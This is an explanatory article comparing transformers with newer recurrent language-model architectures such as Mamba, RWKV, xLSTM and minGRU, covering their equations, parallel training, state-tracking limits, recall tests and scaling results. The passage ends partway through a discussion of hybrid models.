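# Whether alternative architectures matching transformers show the transformer was not unique

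## What would it mean for the transformer to be unique?

Vaswani, Shazeer and six colleagues at Google introduced the transformer, a neural-network architecture, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). An architecture specifies which computations a network's layers perform, but not the network's size, its training data or how it is trained. GPT, Claude and Gemini all descend from the 2017 design. Before it, the leading language models were recurrent networks, which process a text one step at a time. The most successful of these was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a design from 1997. Since 2021 researchers have built new recurrent architectures that come close to transformers on many measures, and some people take this as evidence that the transformer was one of several workable designs.

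The disputed view holds that a single architectural idea unlocked modern AI. TDWI's *What Is the Transformer Architecture?* (2026), an explainer for data professionals, attributes the rapid progress since 2017 to "one architectural insight" combined with enough scale and data, and explicitly rejects the explanation that it came from a series of incremental improvements. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, was blunter on stage with seven of the transformer's eight inventors in 2024. "Everything that we're enjoying today can be traced back to that moment," he said, according to NVIDIA.

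In early 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a room of students that he bet there was another architecture to find that would be "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". He was very probably speaking at TreeHacks, a student hackathon at Stanford, on 14 February. Dubach quotes the sentence in full in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, and Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took it as an admission that bigger models would not suffice. Altman's remark is about the size of the gain, and since he expects another as large, he can hardly think the transformer is the only good architecture. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) also reports him naming a different "one idea" behind OpenAI's progress, that scaling up deep learning seemed to matter. He could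 therefore consider the transformer a very big improvement without thinking that all of that progress depended on it.

### How an early word reaches a late prediction

A language model is a sequence model that takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives, at each position, a probability for every token that might come next. For example, after "The keys that the caretaker left on the kitchen table", the next word should be "were", not "was", because "keys" is plural. "Keys" is the second word, but the model makes its prediction at the tenth, after the singular nouns "caretaker" and "table", which wrongly suggest "was". Some part of the network has to move information from position 2 to position 10. This part is called the sequence mixing, and it is where LSTMs and transformers differ most.

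A recurrent network moves information by means of a state, a list of numbers of fixed size that it updates at every token:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the token at step t in the form of a vector, hₜ₋₁ is the state left over from the step before, and F is a learned function, the same at every step. The LSTM adds a second store, the memory cell c, along with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that scale what passes through them:

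cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old cell the network keeps, and the input gate iₜ sets how much of the new content gₜ it adds. The network computes fₜ, iₜ and gₜ from the current token xₜ and the previous state hₜ₋₁, which is a filtered copy of the previous cell.

In the example, "keys" leaves a trace in the cell at step 2 that has to survive eight updates. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, 43% of the trace remains at step 10; if it stays at 0.99, 92% remains. Over a thousand steps, even a gate of 0.99 leaves less than a twenty-thousandth. Training can push the gate closer to 1, and the design was meant to retain information for a long time. But everything else worth keeping from the text has to fit into the same fixed set of numbers.

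Attention does away with the chain. From each position the layer computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update position 10, it multiplies the query at position 10 with the key of every position up to that point, which yields one score per position. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the sum of the values in those proportions. Vaswani and colleagues write this for all positions at once:

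Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the number of dimensions in each key. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing with dₖ, since very large scores would leave softmax with almost no gradient. In a language model, a mask also sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so that no prediction uses later words. If training has made the query at "table" match the key at "keys", information passes from "keys" to "table" in one step, however far apart the two words are.

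A weighted average can blur the information it combines, so the 2017 model ran eight attention computations, or heads, in parallel in each layer. Because the attention formula doesn't account for word order, the model also added a position signal to each token's vector.

Translation systems already used attention before 2017, almost always with a recurrent network. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent network. Llion Jones, one of the eight co-authors, recalled at the NVIDIA event that the team had begun "throwing bits of the model away" to see how much worse it would get, and to their surprise it got better. If there was one insight, it was that attention could work without recurrence.

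### Parallel training and its price

During training the whole text is available from the start, so a model could in principle make its predictions at every position simultaneously. An LSTM cannot do this because its gates at step 1,000 depend on the state at step 999, and so on back to the first word. Because F is nonlinear, no simple algebra collapses this chain into a few large operations, though newer recurrent architectures change F to make that possible. A trainer can still run many texts in parallel, but memory limits how many, and the limit tightens as texts get longer. Graphics processors get their speed from doing thousands of multiplications at once, so a long chain of small dependent steps leaves much of the chip idle.

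Attention computes the scores for all pairs of positions in a single matrix multiplication. This helps in training and in processing a prompt, but a transformer still generates new text one token at a time.

Vaswani and colleagues compared the two kinds of layer as follows, where n is the number of tokens and d is the width of the vectors. The entries show how each quantity grows, ignoring constant factors.

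| | Self-attention | Recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per layer | n² · d | n · d² |
| Steps that must run in sequence | constant | n |
| Longest path between two positions | constant | n |

The path length affects learning as well as speed. The correction signal in training travels back along the same path, and a short path makes a distant dependency easier to learn.

In the first row, attention can require far more computation than recurrence. The standard 2017 model had a width of 512. For a sentence of 50 tokens, the formulas give about 1.3 million operations for attention and 13 million for a recurrent layer. The two are equal at 512 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, attention needs about 5 trillion operations and the recurrent layer 26 billion, so attention needs nearly 200 times as many. For translating single sentences, the task of the original paper, attention usually needed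 fewer operations and could also run in parallel. The quadratic growth in computation became a problem as people gave the models longer texts, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls self-attention prohibitively slow for very long sequences.

How much memory attention needs depends on how it is implemented. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives memory as growing with n², because a plain implementation stores a score for every pair of tokens. More efficient implementations never hold all the scores at once, so *Unifying Linear-Time Attention via Latent Probabilistic Modelling* (2024) gives the memory for standard attention as growing only in proportion to n. During generation, however, a transformer has to keep the keys and values of all the tokens so far. Dubach estimates that this cache takes up roughly 320 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters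 and a text of a million tokens. A recurrent model's state stays the same size regardless of the length of the text.

This is why practical transformers have a context window, a maximum length set in advance. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) points out that whatever falls outside it is lost. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers*, written from the perspective of recurrent-model research, compares transformers to databases, which store every item, and recurrent models to brains, which compress what they take in. On this view, the two kinds of model are good at different things, so choosing between them involves more than efficiency.

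### Measuring whether one architecture matches another

The usual measure of a language model is its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of text it has not seen. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39, and one that always gives it a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. No model reaches zero, because text is partly unpredictable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) sets the lowest achievable loss in its experiments at 1.9, which corresponds to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

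Above the floor, loss tends to fall along a power law as training compute C (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training) goes up:

loss − floor = a · C^(−α)

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and the scaling exponent α is its steepness. The exponents are small. When α is 0.10, doubling the compute reduces the excess loss by about 7%.

A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute, so it is useful to convert one into the other. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method reduces the training compute needed to match an old method's loss. Gundlach and colleagues treat this gain as a function of compute rather than a single number. If the old method uses compute C and the new one reaches the same loss with C/f(C), the gain at that scale is f(C).

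An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose an old architecture has an exponent of 0.08 and a new one has an exponent of 0.10, and one unit of compute is the amount at which they perform equally well. To match the old architecture at compute C, the new one needs only C^0.8, which is less by a factor of C^0.2. That factor is 10 at 100,000 units and 100 at 10 billion units, even though neither architecture has been improved.

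Suppose instead that both architectures have an exponent of 0.10, and that the new one has 20% less excess loss at every scale. The gain is about 9.3 at any budget. The two cases would look almost the same in a single comparison at 100,000 units, but they differ enormously at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude from small experiments that the gain from LSTM to transformer grows with the compute budget.

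The measure counts operations rather than training time, so a gain computed this way leaves out the advantage of parallel training. An LSTM that leaves most of a chip idle while it works through its steps in sequence scores no worse than a model that keeps the chip busy with the same number of operations.

### Three things "unique" could mean

Calling the transformer unique could mean that no other architecture can reach the same capabilities, whatever resources it is given. A single model without attention that does what transformers do would refute this uniqueness of capability. A proof, or a consistent experimental result, that models with a fixed-size state fail at tasks people care about would support it. Matching a transformer's loss is weaker evidence against uniqueness than it looks, because loss is an average over all tokens. A recurrent model could do slightly better on ordinary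 prose and still fail on the few tokens that require it to repeat a name or a number exactly.

Noam Shazeer, another of the inventors, does not seem to hold this view. At the NVIDIA event he compared recurrent networks to steam engines and transformers to internal combustion, and said that people "could have done the industrial revolution on the steam engine", only with much more pain. This is a claim that the transformer is uniquely efficient, so other architectures might achieve the same results, but less efficiently. Testing it requires comparing architectures at matched compute, with equally careful tuning, over a range of sizes wide enough to reveal a difference in scaling exponents. The comparison should also include training time, memory and the resources needed to run the finished model. The answer can also depend on the hardware. Dubach argues that the transformer won because it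 ran well in parallel on graphics processors, and the ranking might have been different on other kinds of chips.

The transformer could also be unique in its timing, meaning that without it the field would not have found anything as good for a long while. This is a question about history, so benchmarks cannot settle it. The relevant evidence is what other groups were already trying in 2017, what obstacles they faced, and how much the later architectures drew on work on transformers. Vaswani and colleagues cite two translation models, ByteNet and ConvS2S, that were also designed to reduce sequential computation, using convolutions (layers that combine neighbouring positions) in place of recurrence. Huang's sentence does not help much on this point, because today's systems can trace their descent to the 2017 paper even if somebody else would have published something equivalent a year later.

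The transformer could be unique in one of these three senses but not in another. A recurrent model built in 2024 that equals a transformer at the same cost would show that the transformer was not unique in capability or, as of 2024, in cost. It would leave open whether anyone would have built such a model in 2018, without a transformer to measure it against or the training methods that people later worked out on transformers.

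## How do the newer recurrent architectures work?

Unlike the LSTM, the newer recurrent architectures can train in parallel, because they restrict the update to a linear recurrence:

hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + bₜ

At each step, the new state is the old state times a factor aₜ, plus an input bₜ. Both aₜ and bₜ can depend on the current token but not on the old state, so each state depends linearly on the one before it. The network still has nonlinear functions within each step and between its layers.

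### Running the recurrence in parallel

Because no factor depends on the state, a computer can work out every a and b before it starts. Two linear steps in a row also make a single linear step. Applying (a₁, b₁) and then (a₂, b₂) to a state h gives

a₂(a₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

which is one step with the factor a₂a₁ and the input a₂b₁ + b₂.

For example, four tokens might have a = (0.5, 0.75, 0.5, 0.8) and b = (1, 1, 3, 2), with a starting state of 0. Processing them one at a time gives states of 1, 1.75, 3.875 and 5.1. Alternatively, one processor can combine the first two steps into (0.375, 1.75) while another combines the last two into (0.4, 4.4). Combining these two pairs gives (0.15, 5.1), so the final state is again 5.1, after two rounds instead of four.

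This procedure is the parallel scan, which Guy Blelloch described in 1990, seven years before the LSTM. For a text of 4,096 tokens, it takes 12 rounds to compute the last state, and a second sweep of about the same length computes the states in between. When the trained model generates text, it instead works one token at a time, using the same amount of computation for each.

### S4 and Mamba

Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré introduced S4 in 2021. It is a state-space model, a type of model from control theory that describes how the hidden state of a system responds to a continuous signal. Cutting time into steps turns it into a recurrence:

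hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ,  yₜ = Cᵀ hₜ

Here xₜ is a single number, one entry of the token's vector, and yₜ is the output. The state hₜ has N numbers, so the model stores N times as much per entry as an LSTM does. The model learns A, B and C during training and then uses the same values at every step. An input from k steps ago therefore always contributes CᵀAᵏB times its value to the output. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) explains that this makes the layer equivalent to a convolution, which can process a whole text in parallel even without a scan.

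Fixed dynamics work well for audio, according to Goomba Lab, but in language some words matter far more than others. The Selective Copying task tests whether a model can pick out the tokens that matter. Sixteen meaningful tokens are scattered among noise in a sequence of 4,096, and the model must reproduce those 16. S4 scored 18.3%.

Gu and Tri Dao released Mamba in December 2023. It makes the dynamics depend on the input:

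hₜ = exp(Δₜ A) hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ Bₜ xₜ,  yₜ = Cₜᵀ hₜ

The layer computes the step size Δₜ, along with Bₜ and Cₜ, from the current token. The entries of A are negative, so every factor that multiplies the old state lies between 0 and 1. If an entry of A is −1, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and gives the new input a weight of 0.01, so the token barely changes the state. A step size of 2 keeps 14% and gives the new input a weight of 2, so the token largely replaces the old state. When Gu and Dao replaced the original layer in the S4 network with this one, accuracy on Selective Copying rose from 18.3% to 97.0%.

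The change ruled out the convolution, so Mamba relies on a scan and on careful management of the chip's memory. Goomba Lab, which Gu leads, says that none of Mamba's three main ingredients was new. Earlier models already had enlarged states and parallel scans, and the input-dependent factor is closely related to the LSTM's gates. The lab credits the combination with bringing Mamba close to transformers in language modelling.

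### RWKV and xLSTM

RWKV began with modifications to transformers. According to the RWKV project's history, its founder Bo Peng found in 2020 that transformers improved when he added an explicit decay with distance and mixed each token with the one before. The first version, from August 2021, was still closer to a transformer than to a recurrent network. RWKV-4, which the project described in a paper in May 2023, keeps two running sums:

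sₜ = e^(−w) ⊙ sₜ₋₁ + e^(kₜ) ⊙ vₜ
nₜ = e^(−w) ⊙ nₜ₋₁ + e^(kₜ)

The layer reads out s divided by n, apart from an extra weight for the current token. This is a weighted average of past values v, in which tokens with larger keys k get more weight and older tokens get less. Attention also takes a weighted average, but it computes new weights for each query. In RWKV-4, a token's weight relative to other tokens depends on its key and age, regardless of what information is needed later.

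RWKV-5 replaced these vectors with matrices:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ diag(w) + vₜ kₜᵀ

The product v kᵀ is a matrix with the entry vᵢkⱼ in row i and column j. Multiplying it by a query q gives v times the dot product k·q, so the result is the value when the query matches the key and zero when the query is perpendicular to it. One matrix can hold many such key-value pairs. The full state grew from 5 numbers to 66 for each unit of width in each layer. RWKV-6 then computed the decay w from the current token, the same change that separates Mamba from S4.

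Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's two inventors, and colleagues arrived at a similar design in *xLSTM* (2024). As *Distil-xLSTM* (2025) describes, the LSTM's memory cell c becomes a square matrix C:

Cₜ = fₜ Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

In the mLSTM version, the gates f and i depend only on the current input, so the model can train in parallel. A second version, the sLSTM, keeps the original LSTM's dependence on the previous state, so it has to train step by step.

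A matrix memory fills up. Keys with 64 dimensions allow at most 64 mutually perpendicular directions, and once there are more pairs than that, looking up one value also brings back parts of others. Decay makes room, but Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, call it a blunt tool because it cannot remove just the value stored under a particular key. DeltaNet, a 2021 design by Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber, can do so:

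Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜkₜᵀ

If the key has length 1 and βₜ is 1, the first term erases whatever the matrix held under kₜ and the second writes vₜ there. Anything under a perpendicular key stays as it was. RWKV-7 extends this rule:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(diag(wₜ) − κₜ(βₜ ⊙ κₜ)ᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

Each channel now has its own decay wₜ and replacement rate βₜ, and the key κₜ for removal can differ from the key kₜ for writing.

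RWKV's guide to model names, with examples up to October 2025, lists RWKV-7 as the latest base architecture. RWKV-8 exists as a series of announced features. The first, DeepEmbed (May 2025), adds a learned vector for every vocabulary item to each feed-forward layer and leaves the recurrence unchanged. *ROSA as Differentiable Sparse Retrieval with an Exact Suffix Automaton*, an independent implementation, describes another feature, ROSA, which retrieves earlier material through a suffix automaton. The automaton grows with the text, so a model that used it would no longer have a fixed-size memory.

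### The LSTM and GRU without feedback to their gates

Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, went back to the LSTM and to the GRU, a simpler gated network from 2014, and removed whatever prevented a scan from training them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was one of the co-authors. The GRU's update is

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

This already looks like a linear recurrence, with 1 − zₜ as the factor. The trouble is that a GRU computes the gate zₜ and the candidate h̃ₜ from the previous state as well as from the token. Feng and colleagues deleted the previous state from both formulas. That left the GRU's other gate with nothing to do, so they removed it, along with the tanh function that confined the candidate to values between −1 and 1. The result is minGRU:

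zₜ = σ(W_z xₜ),  h̃ₜ = W_h xₜ
hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and each W is a learned matrix. For the LSTM they made the same changes, dropped the output gate and rescaled the two remaining gates to add up to 1. This gives minLSTM:

fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ),  iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ),  h̃ₜ = W_h xₜ
hₜ = fₜ/(fₜ + iₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + iₜ/(fₜ + iₜ) ⊙ h̃ₜ

When the state is as wide as the input, minGRU has about 33% of the GRU's parameters and minLSTM about 38% of the LSTM's. Both are close to earlier work, and minGRU is the same as GILR, a 2018 design, with the activation function removed.

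On an NVIDIA T4 graphics processor with sequences of 512 tokens, minGRU completed a training step 175 times faster than the GRU, and minLSTM 235 times faster than the LSTM. At 4,096 tokens, both ratios were above 1,300. These ratios overstate the new models' advantage, because Feng and colleagues wrote all four models in plain PyTorch, a standard programming library, without using its heavily optimised versions of the LSTM and GRU. But the trend with length is as expected from a scan. Between 512 and 4,096 tokens, minGRU's time per step rose only from 2.72 to 3.25 milliseconds, about the same as Mamba's, while the GRU's grew in proportion to the length. The minimal models used about 88% more memory in training than the originals.

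Feng and colleagues tested the models on four kinds of task, including Selective Copying, where one layer of minGRU reached 37.0% accuracy, two layers 96.8% and three layers 99.5%. Three layers of minLSTM reached 96.0%. Depth helps because the first layer's output already contains information about earlier tokens, so the gates in the second layer can depend on the past.

In the second test, the models learned to control simulated walking and running robots from recorded data. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, minGRU averaged 78.2 across nine datasets and minLSTM averaged 78.1, compared with 78.8 for a Mamba-based model and 76.4 for a transformer.

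The third group combined six artificial problems, such as sorting and following moves around a circle, with three tests on long sequences. minLSTM averaged 0.73, xLSTM 0.71, Mamba 0.64 and a Llama-style transformer 0.48. The other models' scores came from the xLSTM paper, not from new runs. One of minLSTM's largest leads over xLSTM was on ListOps, a test of long nested calculations, where it scored 0.59 against 0.41. Without the convolution and feed-forward layer that Feng and colleagues added around the recurrence, minLSTM scored 0.46 on ListOps.

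The fourth test was language modelling at a very small scale. The models learned to predict the next character in the works of Shakespeare from a training set of 1,003,854 characters. Each model had three layers and a width of 384, which gives a transformer roughly 5 million parameters.

| Model | Test loss | Training steps to best result |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.547 | 2,000 |
| minGRU | 1.548 | 575 |
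| minLSTM | 1.555 | 625 |
| Mamba | 1.575 | 400 |

A loss of 1.55 corresponds to choosing among about 4.7 equally likely characters. The recurrent models reached that loss in fewer training steps, and the transformer later overfitted, fitting peculiarities of the training text. With so little text, the experiment provides almost no evidence about how the architectures compare as data and compute grow. The RWKV-7 models trained on 1.6 to 5.6 trillion tokens, over a million times as much. Feng and colleagues attribute the small scale to their older graphics processors, which had 16 gigabytes of memory, and argue that the results would probably hold at larger scales because minGRU and minLSTM resemble larger recurrent models. This analogy gives some reason for optimism, but they did not test it.

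### Tracking a state that changes

Removing the old state from the gates makes the network less able to follow changes. For example, if someone presses a light switch many times, a model tracking whether the light is on has to compute whether the number of presses so far is odd or even, a problem known as parity. An LSTM can solve it for sequences of any length because the effect of a press can depend on the current state.

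A linear recurrence with factors between 0 and 1 can't keep track of whether a light is on or off through an arbitrarily long series of switch presses. Every press applies the same a and b, so the state either settles towards a fixed value or keeps growing in one direction. After enough presses, finite precision makes consecutive states indistinguishable, such as those after 1,000 and 1,001 presses, although the light is off in one case and on in the other. Building on work by Sarrof and colleagues, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) prove in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that stacking a fixed number of such layers does not help. minGRU and minLSTM have the same limitation because their factors also lie between 0 and 1. Feng and colleagues acknowledged that their models trade expressiveness for efficiency in an interview with RBC Borealis, the Canadian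 bank laboratory where several of them worked.

Allowing negative factors fixes this. If each press multiplies the state by −1 and then adds 1, a state that starts at 0 alternates between 1 and 0. Grazzi and colleagues do this by replacing a factor s between 0 and 1 with 2s − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. The change requires no extra computation. When the factor is a matrix, as in DeltaNet, its eigenvalues (the amounts by which it stretches or flips particular directions) must be allowed to be negative.

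They trained models on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. On the scale below, 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. In modular arithmetic, results wrap around, like hours on a clock.

| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| mLSTM | 0.087 | 0.040 |
| sLSTM | 1.000 | 0.787 |
| Mamba, original | 0.000 | 0.095 |
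| Mamba, negative values allowed | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet, original | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet, negative values allowed | 1.000 | 0.971 |

The transformer also fails at this task, so the new recurrent models are weaker than the LSTM here but not weaker than the transformer. With a fixed number of layers, both transformers and Mamba-style models also fail at a harder problem, following five objects through any number of arbitrary rearrangements. Tracking chess moves or the values in a running program can be at least as hard.

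Negative values are not enough for counting in threes. That needs a state that cycles through three values, and multiplying by a negative number only alternates between two. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses complex numbers, which can rotate the state, so that three turns of 120 degrees bring it back to where it started. The model almost perfectly solved arithmetic tasks on which Mamba-2 did no better than guessing. RWKV-7 can track more kinds of systems because its matrices are non-diagonal. Peng and colleagues prove that a fixed number of its layers can track any system with finitely many states.

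Training may not find suitable weights even when a proof shows that they exist. In the experiments by Grazzi and colleagues, every model failed on the full five-object problem before sequences reached 30 steps. Their modified language models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, trained stably and performed about as well as the originals, and DeltaNet improved on code and mathematics. Peng and colleagues ran into instability and allowed only part of the negative range in their released models.

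### Attention computed as a recurrence

The final state in the earlier four-token example can also be computed without the intermediate states. The first input, 1, is multiplied by 0.75, 0.5 and 0.8, so it contributes 0.3. The second contributes 0.4, the third 2.4 and the fourth 2, for a total of 5.1. The state at each position is likewise a weighted sum of the inputs so far, so one multiplication by a triangular matrix of weights, L, can produce the states at every position.

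Dao and Gu apply this to a model with a matrix state, where B, C and x play the roles of key, query and value. If the factor is a single number at each step, as in their Mamba-2, the whole layer is equivalent to

Y = (L ⊙ QKᵀ) V

This is the attention formula without the softmax and with a mask L that shrinks each score by the product of the factors between the two positions. A computer can evaluate it like attention, by computing a score for every pair of positions, or as a recurrence, by updating a fixed-size state. Both methods give the same outputs, but the recurrence takes much less computation on long texts.

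The equivalence does not cover the attention in ordinary transformers. Without softmax, decay or a mask, (QKᵀ)V equals Q(KᵀV), and KᵀV stays the same size however long the text is. Softmax prevents this regrouping because it has to be applied to the individual scores first, so a transformer keeps all its keys. Dao and Gu say that the connection holds only for certain kinds of attention. They also say that Katharopoulos and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that one of these kinds is a recurrent network.

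Mamba-2 applies this result by splitting the text into blocks, using the attention form inside each block and passing a recurrent state between blocks. This makes its core layer 2 to 8 times faster than Mamba's, because the attention form uses large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors are built for. Dao and Gu said one of their aims was to bring optimisations developed for transformers to state-space models.

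### What the models share with transformers

Besides sequence mixing, each transformer layer has a feed-forward network, which processes every position separately. Residual connections add a module's output to its input, so information and training signals can bypass the module. Normalisation keeps the vectors at a steady scale. Residual connections and layer normalisation both predate the transformer.

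The recurrent models keep most of the transformer's components other than attention. *HFRWKV* (2026) describes an RWKV block as having a time-mixing module and a channel-mixing module, each with layer normalisation before it and a residual connection around it. The channel-mixing module started out as a variant of a transformer's feed-forward layer. Mamba merges the feed-forward part into the same block as the recurrence, and Mamba-2 also has an equivalent of attention heads. For the robot-control tests, Feng and colleagues replaced the attention in an existing transformer design with minLSTM or minGRU. When such a model matches a transformer, the result is therefore evidence about attention but not about the other components, which both models have.

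## Do they match transformers at scale?

Early comparisons between Mamba and transformers used models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared a transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2 with about 8 billion parameters each, all trained at NVIDIA on the same 1.1 trillion tokens with the same settings. It then compared a transformer and a Mamba-2 trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, leaving out the original Mamba because it trained almost three times more slowly than Mamba-2. Mamba's inventors, Gu and Dao, were among the co-authors.

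The table gives percentages of correct answers. The five common tasks test everyday reasoning and school science. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The prompt for this version begins with five solved questions.

| Model | Training tokens | Five common tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.1 trillion | 67.9 | 46.3 |
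| Mamba | 1.1 trillion | 68.1 | 28.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 1.1 trillion | 68.6 | 29.2 |
| Transformer | 3.5 trillion | 68.1 | 50.1 |
| Mamba-2 | 3.5 trillion | 70.6 | 48.7 |

After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, the recurrent models were slightly ahead of the transformer on the common tasks but barely better than guessing on MMLU, which normally lists the options as A to D and asks for a letter. When Waleffe and colleagues left the options out of the prompt and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers, Mamba scored 39.3% and the transformer 39.2%, so the low scores were not due to a lack of knowledge. They hypothesize that recurrent models have trouble connecting the content of an answer to its letter, which attention can do by looking back at the list.

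Longer training nearly closed this gap, but Mamba-2 still learned less from examples in the prompt. The five solved questions raised its MMLU score by 1.5 points and the transformer's by 4.4.

### Exact recall

More training did not help with copying. In the Phonebook test, a model reads a list of random names and phone numbers, sees two example questions with their answers, and must then give one person's number. The transformer was almost always right up to 4,096 tokens, the text length it was trained on. Mamba and Mamba-2 made mistakes beyond about 500 tokens, and Mamba-2 still did so after 3.5 trillion tokens of training. Their wrong answers tended to have several correct digits in the right places, which Waleffe and colleagues call fuzzy memory.

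Any model with a fixed-size state must fail this test if the phone book is long enough. A state of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ values. Once there are more possible phone books than that, two different books must leave the model in the same state, and it will give the same answers about both. This argument doesn't apply to a transformer, because its cache grows with every token.

This limit is far above 500 tokens, however. Going by its published dimensions, the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 has a state of about 59 million numbers, which at 16 bits each could in principle hold about 40 million seven-digit phone numbers. The model fails much earlier because each matrix in its state has room for only 128 mutually perpendicular keys, and the model writes to every matrix at each token in the phone book. The transformer stores 262,144 numbers for each token, so by 225 tokens its cache is already larger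 than Mamba-2's whole state.

A recurrent model must also select what to keep before it receives the question. When Waleffe and colleagues specified in advance whose phone number the models would have to give, recall improved but still broke down before 4,096 tokens. Receiving the question late therefore explains only part of the failure.

A bigger state or a better update rule can therefore move the point of failure to longer texts, perhaps beyond any length that matters for a given use, but it cannot remove the limit. *Log-Linear Attention* treats the fixed-size state as a fundamental limitation and replaces it with a set of states that grows with the logarithm of the text's length, a compromise between recurrence and attention.

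### Loss as compute grows

The most extensive comparison of scaling is more favourable to recurrence. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) analysed 672 training runs, 380 with xLSTM and 292 with a Llama-2-style transformer. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters and were trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. All the xLSTM models used the mLSTM version and contained no attention.

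xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget tested. The budgets span almost five orders of magnitude, which is wide enough to reveal a serious difference in scaling. xLSTM showed no sign of falling behind as compute grew, unlike the original LSTM, which fell further behind transformers with more compute in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

xLSTM's advantage seems to come from needing less computation. When Beck and colleagues picked the best model size for each compute budget, the best xLSTM was larger than the best transformer, and the results for both architectures lay close to a single line relating loss to size. The two were about equally good at the same size, but recurrence needed fewer operations, so the same budget could train a larger xLSTM. Most runs used texts of 8,192 tokens. As texts get longer, attention takes up more of the compute, so the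 best transformer for a given budget gets smaller, while the best xLSTM stays about the same size.

This result warrants caution for several reasons. The study was run by Hochreiter and other developers of xLSTM, some of them at NXAI, a company that works on the architecture. They trained both architectures with a recipe derived from that of their own 7-billion-parameter xLSTM, and a recipe tuned for the transformer might have narrowed the gap. Llama-2 dates from 2023 and is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models now use a mixture of experts, which splits the feed-forward layers into many parts and uses only a few for each token.

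The comparison also ends well below the compute of leading models. Its largest run used 8.5 × 10²² operations. MiniMax-M2, a transformer from 2025, uses 9.8 billion parameters per token and was trained on 29.2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or about twenty times as many. Even with its lower loss, xLSTM could also fail at Phonebook as Mamba did.

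### Adding a few attention layers

If the trouble is recall, adding a few attention layers might fix it. Waleffe and colleagues tested this with a hybrid. They first varied the share of attention layers in models with 130 million parameters, and loss was lowest when the share was about 8%. Their 8-billion-parameter hybrid had 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers.

After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, the Mamba-2 hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points. It scored 53.6% on MMLU, against 50.1% for the transformer and 48.7% for pure Mamba-2. The hybrid had trailed the transformer on MMLU until about 1.5 trillion tokens into training, so a shorter experiment would have favored the transformer on that test.

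The four attention layers also restored recall. After further training on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, a version of the hybrid answered Phonebook questions perfectly even with phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. On 23 long-text tasks, hybrids with shorter windows matched or slightly beat the transformer on average, but they struggled with three tasks that required combining information from several documents. The hybrid used chips nearly as efficiently as the transformer in training, and Waleffe and colleagues predicted that it would generate tokens up to eight times faster on long texts.

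*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a newer recurrent layer. The paper describes a hybrid model from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. The model has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Three out of every four sequence-mixing layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which despite its name is a linear recurrence that refines DeltaNet's erase-and-write rule. The fourth uses multi-head latent attention, a form of full attention that compresses the keys and values in its cache.

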